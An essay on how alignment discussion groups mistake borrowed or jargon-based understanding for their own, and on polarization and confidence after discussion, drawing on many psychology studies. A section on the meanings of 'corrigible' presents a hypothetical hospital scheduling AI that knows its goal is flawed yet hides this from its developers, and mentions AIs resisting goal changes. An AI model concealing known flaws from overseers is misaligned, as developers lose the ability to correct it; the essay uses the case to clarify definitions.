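Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared four versions of a chatbot built on the same language model. They assigned each of 85 people, mostly students, to one version. The standard version gave a full answer immediately. Of the other three, one asked users to explain the answer back, another presented counterarguments, and the third gave hints but withheld the solution. Participants had six to eight minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

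Users of the standard version rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but scored 1.90 out of 3 on it and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, the lowest grades of the four groups. Those who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.32, and scored 2.36 on the concept. As percentages of each scale's range, the standard group's self-rating was 91 and its concept score was 63, compared with 83 and 79 for the group that explained. This conversion is crude, because a person who ticks 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily predicting full marks, but the gap between self-rating and score is clearly wider in the standard group.

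The differences in grades are less certain than this suggests. The four groups' grades on the concept did not differ by more than chance could explain. On the puzzle, only the version with hints clearly beat the standard one after Eleftheriou and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The standard version also gave longer answers and lacked the summaries and quizzes that the others offered, so more than one feature could have made the difference. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, it can't show whether people would have judged themselves more accurately after reading a book. It does show that users can feel almost sure of themselves after getting a complete answer from a chatbot and still have a good deal to learn. One participant said the standard version "simplifies things so it goes faster".

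### A senior member and a well-known post

Suppose eight people meet to discuss the Goodhart argument. Seven of them assume that the eighth, who has worked on alignment for years, could defend step 4. She once could, but now she just remembers that a well-known post covers it, and that post, like the LessWrong wiki page, gives only the short form of the argument. Nobody in the group can defend step 4, though each of them has a reason to think a defense is available.

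Rabb told The Brown Daily Herald in *Study reveals people's inflated senses of their own knowledge* (2017) that relying on others for information can create an "echo chamber" in which no one understands a thing thoroughly. But applying the effect to a discussion group is an inference, because the experiments measured how strangers rated their own understanding of rocks and policies they had just read about. They did not show that members of a working group mistake one another's understanding for their own.

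The effect could be stronger in a discussion group than in any of the experiments because access is easier. The senior member is in the room, and the post is on everybody's phone. By the same reasoning, the effect should be weaker when a member hears that researchers at some company have worked out an answer but can't publish it than when the answer is in a public post.

Members of a group also tend to feel alike, and in Jones and Haga's court study, participants who thought the evaluator's attitudes resembled their own borrowed more understanding. Felt similarity accounted for part of the effect. However, Jones and Haga did not control how similar participants felt to the evaluator, and an evaluator who understood the method may have seemed more similar because of that understanding. Whether the evaluator had one year of experience or more than 15 made no significant difference. If that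 holds for discussion groups, people could borrow understanding as readily from an articulate peer as from a senior researcher.

Other features should make the effect weaker. Members have usually read something about the argument, so they have more information than a sentence about who understands it. They also meet the senior member every week and can ask her to fill in the step, which Sloman and Rabb's participants could not do with the geologists. Relying on her may be a reasonable way to decide what to believe, but few members will ask about a step they think they already understand.

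The group cannot count on the senior member to notice either. Wilkenfeld (2016) studied how people use the word "understand", and the results suggested that they use it to identify experts, the people others defer to. So members who say that she understands the argument may mean that they are willing to take her word for it, without having checked anything. If she does explain it, she may overestimate how much the others understood. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* reports an experiment in which native Mandarin speakers talked to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers overestimated how much the Americans understood, even after learning that they did not know the language, and the Americans overestimated it too. Members of a reading group share a language, but both the speaker and the listeners can make the same mistake when an explanation goes by too quickly.

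The members who know the least may also be the worst at judging how much they understand. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, the quarter of learners who did worst on a test after watching explainer videos overrated their understanding the most, while those who did best slightly underrated theirs. Some of this pattern comes from the method, because people with the lowest scores have more room to overrate themselves and some of them were just unlucky on the test. It would still be unwise to expect newcomers to notice on their own which parts of an argument they understand and which parts they have only heard that others understand.

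The experiments with a neutral version suggest that a senior member's admission of ignorance would affect a group more than praise for her understanding. If people assume by default that somebody understands, her silence is enough, and praising her grasp of the argument would change little. But her saying "I can't actually fill in step 4" should lower everyone's estimate of their own understanding, even among members who had never thought about the step. To check this, a researcher could have members of real groups rate their understanding privately before and after such an admission, and then write out the step. The ratings alone would not be enough, since a member who does know what step 4 is for might also lose confidence on hearing that the expert doesn't.

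## What can a shared technical term hide?

A member who cannot fill in step 4 of the Goodhart argument may still have a name for it. If someone asks her why a very high score on a proxy should go with a worthless outcome, she can answer "extremal Goodhart", Manheim and Garrabrant's term for failures at unusual values of a measure. The term saves time if she could also describe what happens at those values. Otherwise, the group still lacks an explanation, and it may like her answer better because it includes the term.

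Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested whether people prefer explanations that contain jargon. They ran nine studies with 6,698 people and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants read about why crystals form in wine, why some candy gives off light when crushed, and how scented candles might cause bladder cancer. Each person read one explanation in plain words, one with jargon added, and one with jargon replacing some of the plain words, then rated each on seven-point scales for how satisfying and comprehensible it was.

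The three studies differed in how much the explanations explained. Circular ones only restated the fact, as in "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". The version with added jargon also mentioned that "charged leptons collide". Minimal explanations gave part of the mechanism, and complete ones gave all the main steps. Compared with plain words, jargon changed the average ratings as follows:

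| Explanation | Jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | added | +0.68 | −0.10 |
| Circular | in place of plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | added | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Minimal | in place of plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | added | −0.08 | −0.55 |
| Complete | in place of plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

The three changes of 0.10 or less could be due to chance. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, although it never made an explanation easier to follow and usually made it harder. People were not completely fooled, since circular explanations with jargon still scored roughly a point lower than complete ones in plain words.

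Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar word fills it. The 1,014 people they asked saw fewer gaps in circular explanations when these contained jargon. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations too, so trust in the source can't be the only reason that circular ones seemed better. In two further studies, invented words such as "dryholysis" for hydrolysis also made circular explanations seem better, even though readers couldn't have learned anything about the topic from these words.

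### Trying to explain without the jargon

In another of the studies, 512 people read circular explanations, two with jargon and two without. For each topic, they predicted how good other people would find their own explanation, then wrote it and predicted again. They were at first more confident about the topics explained with jargon, but writing lowered their predictions for those topics by 0.42 points and raised them for the plain topics by 0.17. Most people could not reproduce the jargon. Excluding participants who copied from the internet or declined to answer, Cruz and Lombrozo found jargon in only 22 percent of the explanations written about the jargon topics.

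Another 421 people then scored the explanations. The researchers had expected writers who had read jargon to overrate their explanations, but writers underrated them on average whether they had read jargon or not. An analysis not planned in advance found that writers were poor judges of which of their explanations would score well, and worst when they had read jargon but left it out of their own explanation. In those cases, their predictions before writing had almost no correlation with their scores (.06), and the correlation rose to .16 after writing. For topics they had read about in plain words, it rose from .15 to .30.

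The judges were laypeople too, and they scored explanations that kept the jargon almost a point higher than those written from plain texts, so they were partly rewarding use of the right word. Members of a reading group who grade one another could easily do the same, giving "extremal Goodhart" a higher mark than a clumsy description of what happens at extreme values.

Research on a related effect, the "reductive allure," is a reason for caution. In 2016 psychologists reported that people preferred explanations containing irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to find this in three preregistered experiments, some of which used identical materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than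 researchers thought and may be changing over time. The team's conference abstract, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), reports that neither politicized topics nor participants' own politics made a difference.

FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, from a student project. It is weaker evidence because the project also failed to show clearly that people prefer good explanations to bad ones. That effect was strong in the original study, so a project that missed it could easily have missed a smaller one.

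None of this refutes Cruz and Lombrozo. Their jargon came from the relevant field and seemed to name a cause, and they found the gain for circular explanations in six studies. But the same two researchers ran all six, using the same five topics. Their participants also knew almost nothing about those topics, and they think better-informed or more skeptical readers might react differently. The finding probably applies better to someone in their first month in an alignment group than to someone in their third year.

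### One word, several concepts

People who read the word "dryholysis" could at least tell that they didn't know it, but a member who says "corrigible" every week has no unfamiliar word to alert them, and may not suspect that another member means something else by it.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the concepts people attach to a single common word. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one animal or politician to think about. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants saw every question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

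When asked twice, participants gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, so they were not just guessing. Yet two people picked at random agreed only 50 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. Participants expected much more agreement. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they thought about two-thirds of others would answer as they did. Most people whose answer almost nobody shared still believed they were in the majority.

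To count concepts, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that groups people with similar answers. The model is biased toward a small number of groups and adds one only if it explains the answers better. With up to 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They then estimated how many more groups a larger sample would have revealed with a method ecologists use to count species, which assumes that a sample with many one-person groups has probably missed many others. If *f*₁ groups contain one person and *f*₂ contain two, the number of unseen groups is roughly *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). For example, if 100 people fall into 12 groups, four with one member and two with two, the formula adds 16/4 = 4 unseen groups, for a total of 16. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

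That number depends on what counts as a concept. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree on which birds are finches. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. People who disagree only about whether seals are graceful will rarely misunderstand each other when they talk about seals.

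Many alignment terms describe systems that nobody has built, so members of a discussion group have no real examples to point to and can check a definition only against other sentences and imagined cases. They have usually read some of the same definitions, though, so their concepts should vary less than the general public's. It is less clear whether they would also be better at guessing how far others agree with them.

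### Why familiarity doesn't solve the problem

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) found in *The closeness-communication bias* that people who know each other well can be overconfident about being understood, so they may not notice such differences any sooner. In their experiment, two couples sat in a circle, facing away from one another. A speaker read out ten ambiguous phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings, such as suspicion of an affair or curiosity about a surprise party. The three listeners each picked a meaning, and the speaker guessed how many phrases each had understood.

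In one version, with 60 students, speakers expected their partners to do much better than the strangers, but the partners did only slightly better, by a margin that could be due to chance. In another, with 24 couples who had been married for 14 years on average, speakers again expected more of their spouses, but the spouses did no better than strangers. Both speakers and listeners felt more confident with a spouse, but their confidence was unrelated to how often they were right.

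A separate experiment suggests why. A participant moved objects around a grid on instructions from someone who could not see all of them. For example, the instruction might be to move "the mouse" when the participant could see both a computer mouse and a toy mouse, but the toy was hidden from the other person. Participants looked at the hidden object about as often with a friend giving the instructions as with a stranger. But they were slower to correct themselves with a friend, and moved the wrong object in 24 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent with a stranger. They started from their own point of view with both, but made less effort to take the other person's when that person was a friend.

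Partial familiarity with a language can have a similar effect. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, played 12 ambiguous sentences to Italians who didn't speak Spanish or Chinese, showed them translations, and asked which of four meanings the speaker intended. Those who heard Spanish thought they were right 80 percent of the time, but were right only 40 percent of the time. Those who heard a Chinese dialect thought they were right 54 percent of the time and did no better than chance, at 26 percent. So the Italians understood Spanish speakers better, but also overestimated themselves more, by 40 percentage points instead of 28. Native Spanish speakers who heard the Spanish recordings overestimated themselves by 48 points. Mandarin speakers were more overconfident about the Chinese dialect than about Spanish.

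By analogy, a newcomer who recognizes half the words in an alignment discussion may be less aware of what they have missed than a visitor who recognizes none. The analogy is loose, because these listeners were judging a tone of voice and could not ask what the speaker meant. Friends in a discussion group can ask, and Savitsky and colleagues point out that closeness may make people more comfortable asking. Members of an internet forum can also ask, but they can't hear each other's tone of voice. The five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* suggest that people overestimate how well they communicate in writing, partly because they "hear" their own message in a way the reader cannot.

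### What people mean by "corrigible"

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, introduced the word "corrigible" to alignment. They apply it to an AI system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", such as shutting it down or changing its goals. They were concerned that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone gives it a different one.

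Later writers have shortened or broadened the definition. The philosopher Simon Goldstein writes that an AI is corrigible "if it lets humans change its goals". The blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, about an AI model made by the company Anthropic, describes "a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in a 2017 post that he was using the word "in the broadest possible sense". He mostly asked for an AI that would actively help people, for example to find out whether they had built the right AI and to correct their mistakes.

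Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations, and the system has learned to count a canceled operation as a completed one. It can see that its developers would want to fix this, but it doesn't tell them. If they discovered the error and changed its goal, it would not interfere. The system is corrigible by Goldstein's definition, since it lets humans change its goals, but not in Christiano's sense, since it leaves its developers to find the mistake. It is unclear whether the system meets the 2015 definition, because it is hard to say whether a system is cooperating with a correction that nobody has started.

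Suppose thieves copy the system and try to retrain it to commit insurance fraud. It resists them, though it would have accepted any change from its developers. This fits the 2015 definition, which mentions only the system's creators. Goldstein's definition, taken literally, makes the system incorrigible, because thieves are humans. Goldstein might well say he meant authorized humans, but people who learned the word from a one-line definition have no reason to think about thieves until somebody mentions them.

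### How a conversation can confirm both meanings

Yudkowsky's *Double Illusion of Transparency* explains how two people can keep using a word in different senses without realizing it. For example, Ana might use "corrigible" as Goldstein does while Ben uses it as Christiano does.

1. Ana says that a company's next model has to be corrigible. She means that it must not resist changes to its goals, and assumes that her words convey this.
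2. Ben takes her to mean that the model must help its developers find its flaws. That is a sensible thing to say, so he doesn't ask what she meant.
3. Ben agrees, and adds that without corrigibility no other safety measure can be trusted.
4. Ana reads her own meaning into his reply and concludes that he has understood her.
5. She tells him that he is exactly right, and he concludes that he has understood her too.

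Yudkowsky's two illusions are steps 1 and 4, and he fell for both with the listener who repeated his line about Bayes's theorem. He writes that he didn't realize teachers get misleading feedback until he questioned that listener. Ben makes the same two mistakes. In step 2 he assumes he has heard what Ana intended, and in step 5 he assumes she has heard what he intended.

Bayes's theorem, which Yudkowsky was trying to teach, shows what is wrong with Ana's inference. Ben's reply should make her more confident that they mean the same thing only if he would have been less likely to give it had he meant something else. He would have given the same reply either way, so it should not change her confidence, and neither should ten more like it. But if Ana had asked about the hospital's scheduling system, one answer could have revealed the difference.

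This can happen even if Ana and Ben each thoroughly understand their own concept of corrigibility. People can also endorse an argument's conclusion together for years while meaning different things by it.

### What a precise term is good for

Groups don't need to avoid jargon. Savitsky and colleagues accept that shorthand works well between people who share a narrow domain with a limited number of things to refer to. They quote the chef Anthony Bourdain, who could get something done across a busy kitchen by raising an eyebrow at his sous-chef. Misunderstandings start when people move to a less familiar subject and assume their shorthand will still work. A team that builds shutdown mechanisms can use "corrigible" at work without difficulty, then misunderstand each other when they use it to discuss whether an AI should volunteer its own mistakes.

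A term can be useful even to someone who doesn't understand it. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon may help people recognize that they depend on experts, and in their first three studies it made readers more inclined to consult one. That is a sensible reaction for a layperson reading about bladder cancer. A discussion group gets the same benefit if an unfamiliar word prompts someone to ask about it.

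A good term can also mark a distinction that ordinary words blur. "Corrigible" describes whether people could change an AI's goals, which is a separate question from whether those goals are right. A system might share its developers' goals exactly and still resist any attempt to alter them, while another might have learned the wrong goals and accept correction. "Safe" and "obedient" don't separate these cases nearly as well. The word also makes it easier to state a disagreement about design that each side would otherwise need a paragraph to explain. According to Wilbin, who introduces an interview with the researcher Max Harms, earlier approaches mostly treated corrigibility as a constraint on an AI that had other goals, such as making the world good. Harms proposes making deference to human control the AI's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist.

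To keep these benefits, people mostly need to say which sense they are using. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people in alignment use "corrigible" in many different ways and says which one it will follow. In a conversation, a member can describe what they mean without using the word, or say what they would call the hospital's silent scheduler. Either takes less than a minute, but people who are sure they already agree have little reason to do it.

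## What does discussion do to a group's views and confidence?

Once members have sorted out what they mean by "corrigible", they can discuss whether an argument that uses the word is right. Since the 1960s, psychologists have often found that after discussion, a group's average view shifts further in the direction it already leaned, which they call group polarization. Members may instead expect the discussion to average out their differences.

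Suppose five members rate the conclusion of the Goodhart argument from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Before talking they give 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, an average of 6.4. Afterward they give 6, 7, 8, 8 and 8, an average of 7.4. The group has polarized, because it already leaned toward the conclusion (6.4 is above the midpoint of 5) and moved one point further in that direction. If all five had settled on 6.4 instead, they would have come to agree without polarizing. A group of skeptics that went from 3.6 to 2.6 would have polarized just as much, in the other direction.

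Psychologists use "polarization" to mean a shift within one group, whereas in politics it usually means that two camps move apart. Shifts within groups can also push camps apart. In *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, Sunstein describes a Colorado experiment in which liberals and conservatives each discussed political issues among themselves. The liberals, who already favored a treaty on global warming, came to favor it more strongly, while the conservatives went from slightly to strongly against it.

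### From the risky shift to a "law"

The research began with a master's thesis at MIT, Stoner's (1961) *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Most people then expected a committee to compromise and avoid risks. Stoner tested this on male graduate students of industrial management, who read twelve problems. In one, a man with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future. The students had to give the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify taking the new job. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then gave their private opinions again.

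*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that all but one of the groups accepted more risk than their typical member had at first. Of the students' private opinions, 39 percent had shifted toward risk, 16 percent had shifted toward caution, and 45 percent had not changed. Other researchers quickly repeated this "risky shift", but they also found problems that reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. On both kinds of problem, groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and moved most when they started far from the middle.

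According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, a 1969 study by Moscovici and Zavalloni found that a group is likely to polarize on any subject its members feel personally involved in, not only on questions of risk. By 1986, when the psychologist Isenberg reviewed the research, the definition of polarization covered any initial tendency that discussion strengthens. *Group Decision Making*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, cites that review for the view that two explanations of the effect "have stood the test of time".

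Sunstein, a legal scholar, called the finding a law and applied it to juries, courts, legislatures and internet discussion groups. He suggested that a group that meets every month might shift a little each time, until its members held views that none of them would have accepted at the start. He called this a thought experiment and knew of no study that had tested it. Twenty years later, in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), he still wrote that deliberating groups "typically end up in a more extreme position".

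### Two explanations

The first explanation is that groups draw on a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose each of the five members knows two arguments for the Goodhart conclusion that no one else knows, and one argument against it that everyone knows. Once they have shared everything, each member has ten arguments for and one against, so we would expect them to become more convinced. If they had all known the same three arguments, the discussion would have taught them nothing and should not have changed their views.

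The second explanation is that members compare themselves with one another. Someone who thinks she takes AI risk more seriously than most people might give the conclusion a 6. When she learns that others gave it a 7 or an 8, she has to raise her rating to keep seeing herself that way. This differs from conformity, which would pull everyone toward the average and leave the average unchanged.

Both explanations predict that a group with a clear majority will polarize, so researchers had to look for cases where the predictions differ. If comparison matters, people should shift when they learn the others' views without hearing their reasons. According to Sunstein, they do, by about half as much as after a discussion. But he points out that this isn't decisive, because another person's opinion is also evidence. A member who moves from 6 to 7 after seeing the others' ratings may think the others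 know something.

A group split evenly between two camps is a better test. The camps should move apart if members want to stand out in the direction their own camp admires, and closer together if members respond to arguments, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein set up such groups with 455 undergraduates, and the camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. Sunstein adds that the camps converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies such as capital punishment, where most people have already heard the arguments.

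This is strong evidence against comparison as the main cause, though it doesn't rule it out as a contributor. In 1977 Sanders and Baron criticized Vinokur and Burnstein's research. They proposed that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make the shift easier. Vinokur and Burnstein replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were an adequate explanation.

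People may also become more extreme partly by stating their own view again and again, an idea supported by two studies in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995). A sense of belonging can matter too. In an experiment Sunstein describes, psychology students worked either at computers in separate rooms or at desks facing each other. Groups polarized most when members could not see one another and the instructions stressed that they belonged to a group. They polarized least when members were also out of sight but the instructions treated them as individuals. A pseudonymous internet forum with a strong shared identity looks more like the first case, though the students were discussing issues such as nuclear power and had been told what people like them tended to think.

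Discussion can also move a group against its initial leaning. In a study of mock juries that Sunstein helped run, discussion raised punitive damages awards even when the jurors had started low. He suggests that a higher award is easier to argue for, because the case for a lower one has no argument as rousing as "we need to send a powerful signal." Danger may likewise be easier to argue for in alignment discussions, since a case for safety has to address every failure anyone can imagine, while a case for danger needs only one.

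### Groups that do not polarize

If group polarization were a general law, it should survive a change in how people discuss things. Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed 80 studies in *Deliberation and polarization* (2023) and found that 29 reported more polarization after discussion and 31 reported less. The rest found no effect or a mixed one. The design of the discussion made a considerable difference:

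| Kind of discussion | Studies | More polarization | Less polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded members | 11 | 63.6% | 27.3% |
| Mixed members | 42 | 26.2% | 54.8% |
| No facilitator | 25 | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| Facilitator | 46 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| Self-selected members | 14 | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| Random or nearly random sample | 22 | 27.3% | 50.0% |

These are counts of studies, not sizes of effects, and the studies did not all measure the same thing. Some measured a group's shift toward one extreme, others the distance between two camps or how much the camps disliked each other. Psychologists reported increased polarization in 58 percent of their studies and political scientists in 35 percent, perhaps because the two fields design discussions differently or because each tends to publish what it expects to find.

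The best evidence against a general law comes from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public discusses policy. The organizers send everyone a balanced briefing paper and randomly assign them to small groups, each with a moderator who intervenes lightly. Between discussions, participants question a panel of experts. They fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a decision.

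Results are available from 21 of these events, eleven of them in the United States and five in Britain, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gives 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. For each pair, the shift is

*P* = *S* × (average after − average before),

where opinions run from 0 to 1, and *S* is +1 if the group began above the midpoint and −1 if it began below. A positive *P* means that the group polarized. A law of polarization implies that *P* should be positive on average and in well over half the cases. It was positive in 45.4 percent of them, and the average was −0.022, a very slight move toward the middle. In a group of twenty, five people moving a tenth of the scale toward the middle would have produced a slightly larger change.

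Participants did change their minds, by about a fifth of the scale on average, but the changes mostly canceled out. A little of the drift toward the middle may be an artifact. If chance puts a group slightly above the midpoint on the first questionnaire, it will tend to score closer to the midpoint on the second, and *P* will count this as moderation. Only a comparison with people who answered twice without any discussion could show how much this matters.

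*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison for two later online Deliberative Polls run with Meta, the first about the virtual worlds Meta was building and the second about generative AI. Among people who only answered the questionnaires twice, opinions drew slightly closer together on nearly every question. Among those who deliberated, opinions spread out on 28 of 71 questions at the first event and on 4 of 44 at the second, and drew closer together on the others.

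The same researchers compared every pair of participants to see whether the one who was more favorable to a proposal before the event was still more favorable afterward. On the typical question about generative AI, about 34 percent of pairs swapped places among people who deliberated, compared with about 31 percent among people who did not. The difference is small but probably real, since it appeared on almost every question. Most of the swapping would have happened if people had filled in the form again without deliberating. Neither measure shows whether a group's average moved toward an extreme, so these results add to the case against a simple law without testing it directly.

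An alignment reading group has few of the features of a Deliberative Poll. A Deliberative Poll uses a random sample, which includes people who would never have chosen to come and who bring objections with them. Its briefing paper presents arguments on both sides, even if no participant knows them, and its moderator can make room for somebody who disagrees. Deliberative Polls also discourage participants from announcing their overall position before the end, while members of a reading group may begin by announcing theirs. Sunstein noticed in 1999 that Deliberative Polls do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to their setting, in which organizers supply arguments that participants would otherwise have to supply themselves.

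Nobody has separated these features well enough to say which matters most. The table suggests that self-selection alone is not the problem, since volunteers polarized no more often than random samples. But people who volunteer to discuss immigration may well disagree about it, whereas people often join an alignment group because they already find some of the arguments convincing. The results for like-minded groups are therefore more relevant here, but there are only eleven such studies, and three of them found that discussion reduced polarization.

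### More confident, but no more accurate

Discussion can also make people more confident without changing their position. In three studies reported in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people talked to others and then made a final decision alone. When the task was to predict sports results, talking made people more confident but no more accurate, and no better at judging which of their predictions would turn out to be right.

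Heath and Gonzalez then used dilemmas like Stoner's to see whether people were taking in what others told them. If they were, someone who learned that everybody else disagreed should have changed their choice, or at least become less sure of it. Many people did neither. This casts some doubt on the idea that groups shift because members collect new arguments. Heath and Gonzalez propose that people in a discussion mainly build a rationale for their choice because they have to explain it to others, and that explaining it makes them surer. In the third study, people became more confident after building a case for their position without talking to anyone. This result is consistent with the proposal, though Heath and Gonzalez call the test preliminary.

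This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Fisher and Keil's finding that participants rated themselves lower after writing out their arguments. Fisher and Keil asked people how well they could justify a position, while Heath and Gonzalez asked how sure they were of a choice. A member who writes out the Goodhart argument could easily become less satisfied with her explanation of step 4 but also more sure that the conclusion is true. A group that asks only "How confident are you?" will not know which of these she is reporting.

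Acting confident may also make people more confident. Andreassen, Frith and Yon found that when people changed how confidently they spoke to others, their private confidence could change too. A member who sounds certain to win an argument may leave the meeting more certain than before.

Discussion sometimes makes people more accurate. Minson and colleagues (2011) had pairs of people estimate quantities. Their estimates were most accurate when they had to agree on a number through discussion, less accurate when they only exchanged numbers, and least accurate when they estimated alone. But long-term dance partners did not become more accurate when they estimated their scores together, because they shared an inflated view of their own dancing and so could not correct each other.

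### Confidence and common answers

Even without discussion, people tend to be more confident of an answer when many others would give it. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had people answer two-choice questions alone and say how sure they were. Koriat then paired them without having them talk, and took the more confident answer from each pair. This worked well on most tasks. When people had to say which of two displays contained an odd item, for example, the more confident answers were right 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the better member of each pair.

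Koriat also included questions that most people get wrong. Participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was bigger, and some of the pairs were deceptive. The averages for both tasks were:

| Whose answers | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member of the pair | 82.5% correct | 26.6% correct |
| More confident person on each question | 85.9% correct | 19.9% correct |

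On the deceptive questions, the more confident person's answers were right less often than even those of the weaker member of the pair, who was right 25.2 percent of the time. The less confident answers were right most often, at 31.9 percent. In Koriat's example, when two people disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is probably right, but when they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is probably wrong.

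Koriat's explanation is that people answer by thinking of a few considerations, and feel confident when these all favor the same answer. Suppose that 70 percent of the considerations people have about which city is Australia's capital favor Sydney and the rest favor Canberra, and that each person thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. About 78 percent of people will choose Sydney. All three considerations will favor the chosen city for 44 percent of the people who choose Sydney, but for only 12.5 percent of those who choose Canberra. So people who give the more common answer are more often confident in it, whether or not it is right and without knowing what anyone else thinks.

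Members of an alignment group have read many of the same essays, so they draw on similar considerations. If the explanation holds for them, a member's confidence in the Goodhart conclusion partly reflects how one-sided those considerations are. That one-sidedness may also explain their fluency. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz, in *Views That Are Shared With Others Are Expressed With Greater Confidence*, found that people state majority views faster and more confidently, and that this can happen without any pressure to conform. Hesitating before disagreeing may therefore not mean that a member is timid or confused, and members who agree instantly may have thought no harder than those who hesitate.

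This doesn't mean a group should distrust its most confident members. Koriat chose the deceptive questions on purpose, and notes that someone who can't tell which kind of question they face will generally do better by following confidence than by ignoring it. Koriat's pairs also never met, so it is an assumption that a confident member would sway a real group. But alignment groups have no known answers against which to check claims about systems that do not yet exist, so members can't tell whether a question is one where confidence misleads.

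### What a shift has to do with understanding

Polarization is a change in position, which can happen with or without better understanding. Suppose two members both move their ratings of the Goodhart conclusion from 6 to 8. One has heard a good defense of step 4 and could now repeat it, apply it to a new case and say when it would fail. The other has noticed that everyone she respects gave an 8. A third member might stay at 6 and learn more than either, because she now sees which premise she doubts.

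A shift therefore doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Sunstein thinks that individuals who shift are mostly behaving rationally, since it makes sense to move when the most numerous and convincing arguments point one way. On questions of fact, groups often move toward a minority who know the answer. But he worries that people who each respond sensibly to what they hear can still end up mistaken because of what they did not hear.

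The arguments they did hear may also be weaker than they seem. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 groups of American students who discussed political and economic reforms. The more a group's members spoke in favor of a proposal, the more the group's average opinion moved toward it, even among members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger in groups that justified their views better, while new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people adopt well-reasoned arguments. But a language model scored the justifications by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The story of the Soviet shoe factory would score well by that standard, while asking what step 4 is for would not.

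Discussion affects understanding more directly through members' confidence and the objections they hear. Members who feel sure stop asking questions. A member who never hears that very large errors in a proxy might be rare gets no chance to learn that the Goodhart argument depends on how such errors are distributed. She could repeat all five steps of the argument without knowing where it stops applying.

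A group can fail to hear an objection even when one of its members knows it. Sunstein describes an experiment in which groups of three chose among three job applicants, one of whom the researchers had made clearly the best match. Each member received only part of the information, but together the three had enough to identify the best applicant. Almost no group chose that applicant. Members tended to mention good things about the applicant the group was coming to favor and bad things about the others, and kept quiet about the rest. This bias was twice as large in groups that met online.

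An objection can also disappear because the person who would have raised it leaves. Members who dislike where a group is heading are the most likely to leave, which Sunstein thinks can make polarization much worse. If the member who gave the Goodhart conclusion a 5 stops coming, the average of the original five ratings rises from 6.4 to 6.75, even though nobody has changed their mind. The group also loses the person most likely to ask the other four to defend step 4.

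## How much does agreement within a group show?

Once the doubter stops coming, the four remaining members all lean toward the Goodhart conclusion, and each may take the others' agreement as evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how they came to agree.

Suppose ten members each judge whether an argument is sound, and each gets such judgments right 70 percent of the time. At first the argument is as likely to be sound as unsound, which means odds of 1 to 1. A member who calls it sound multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, because members say this of 70 percent of sound arguments and 30 percent of unsound ones. If all ten call it sound and they judged independently, the odds become

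(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1.

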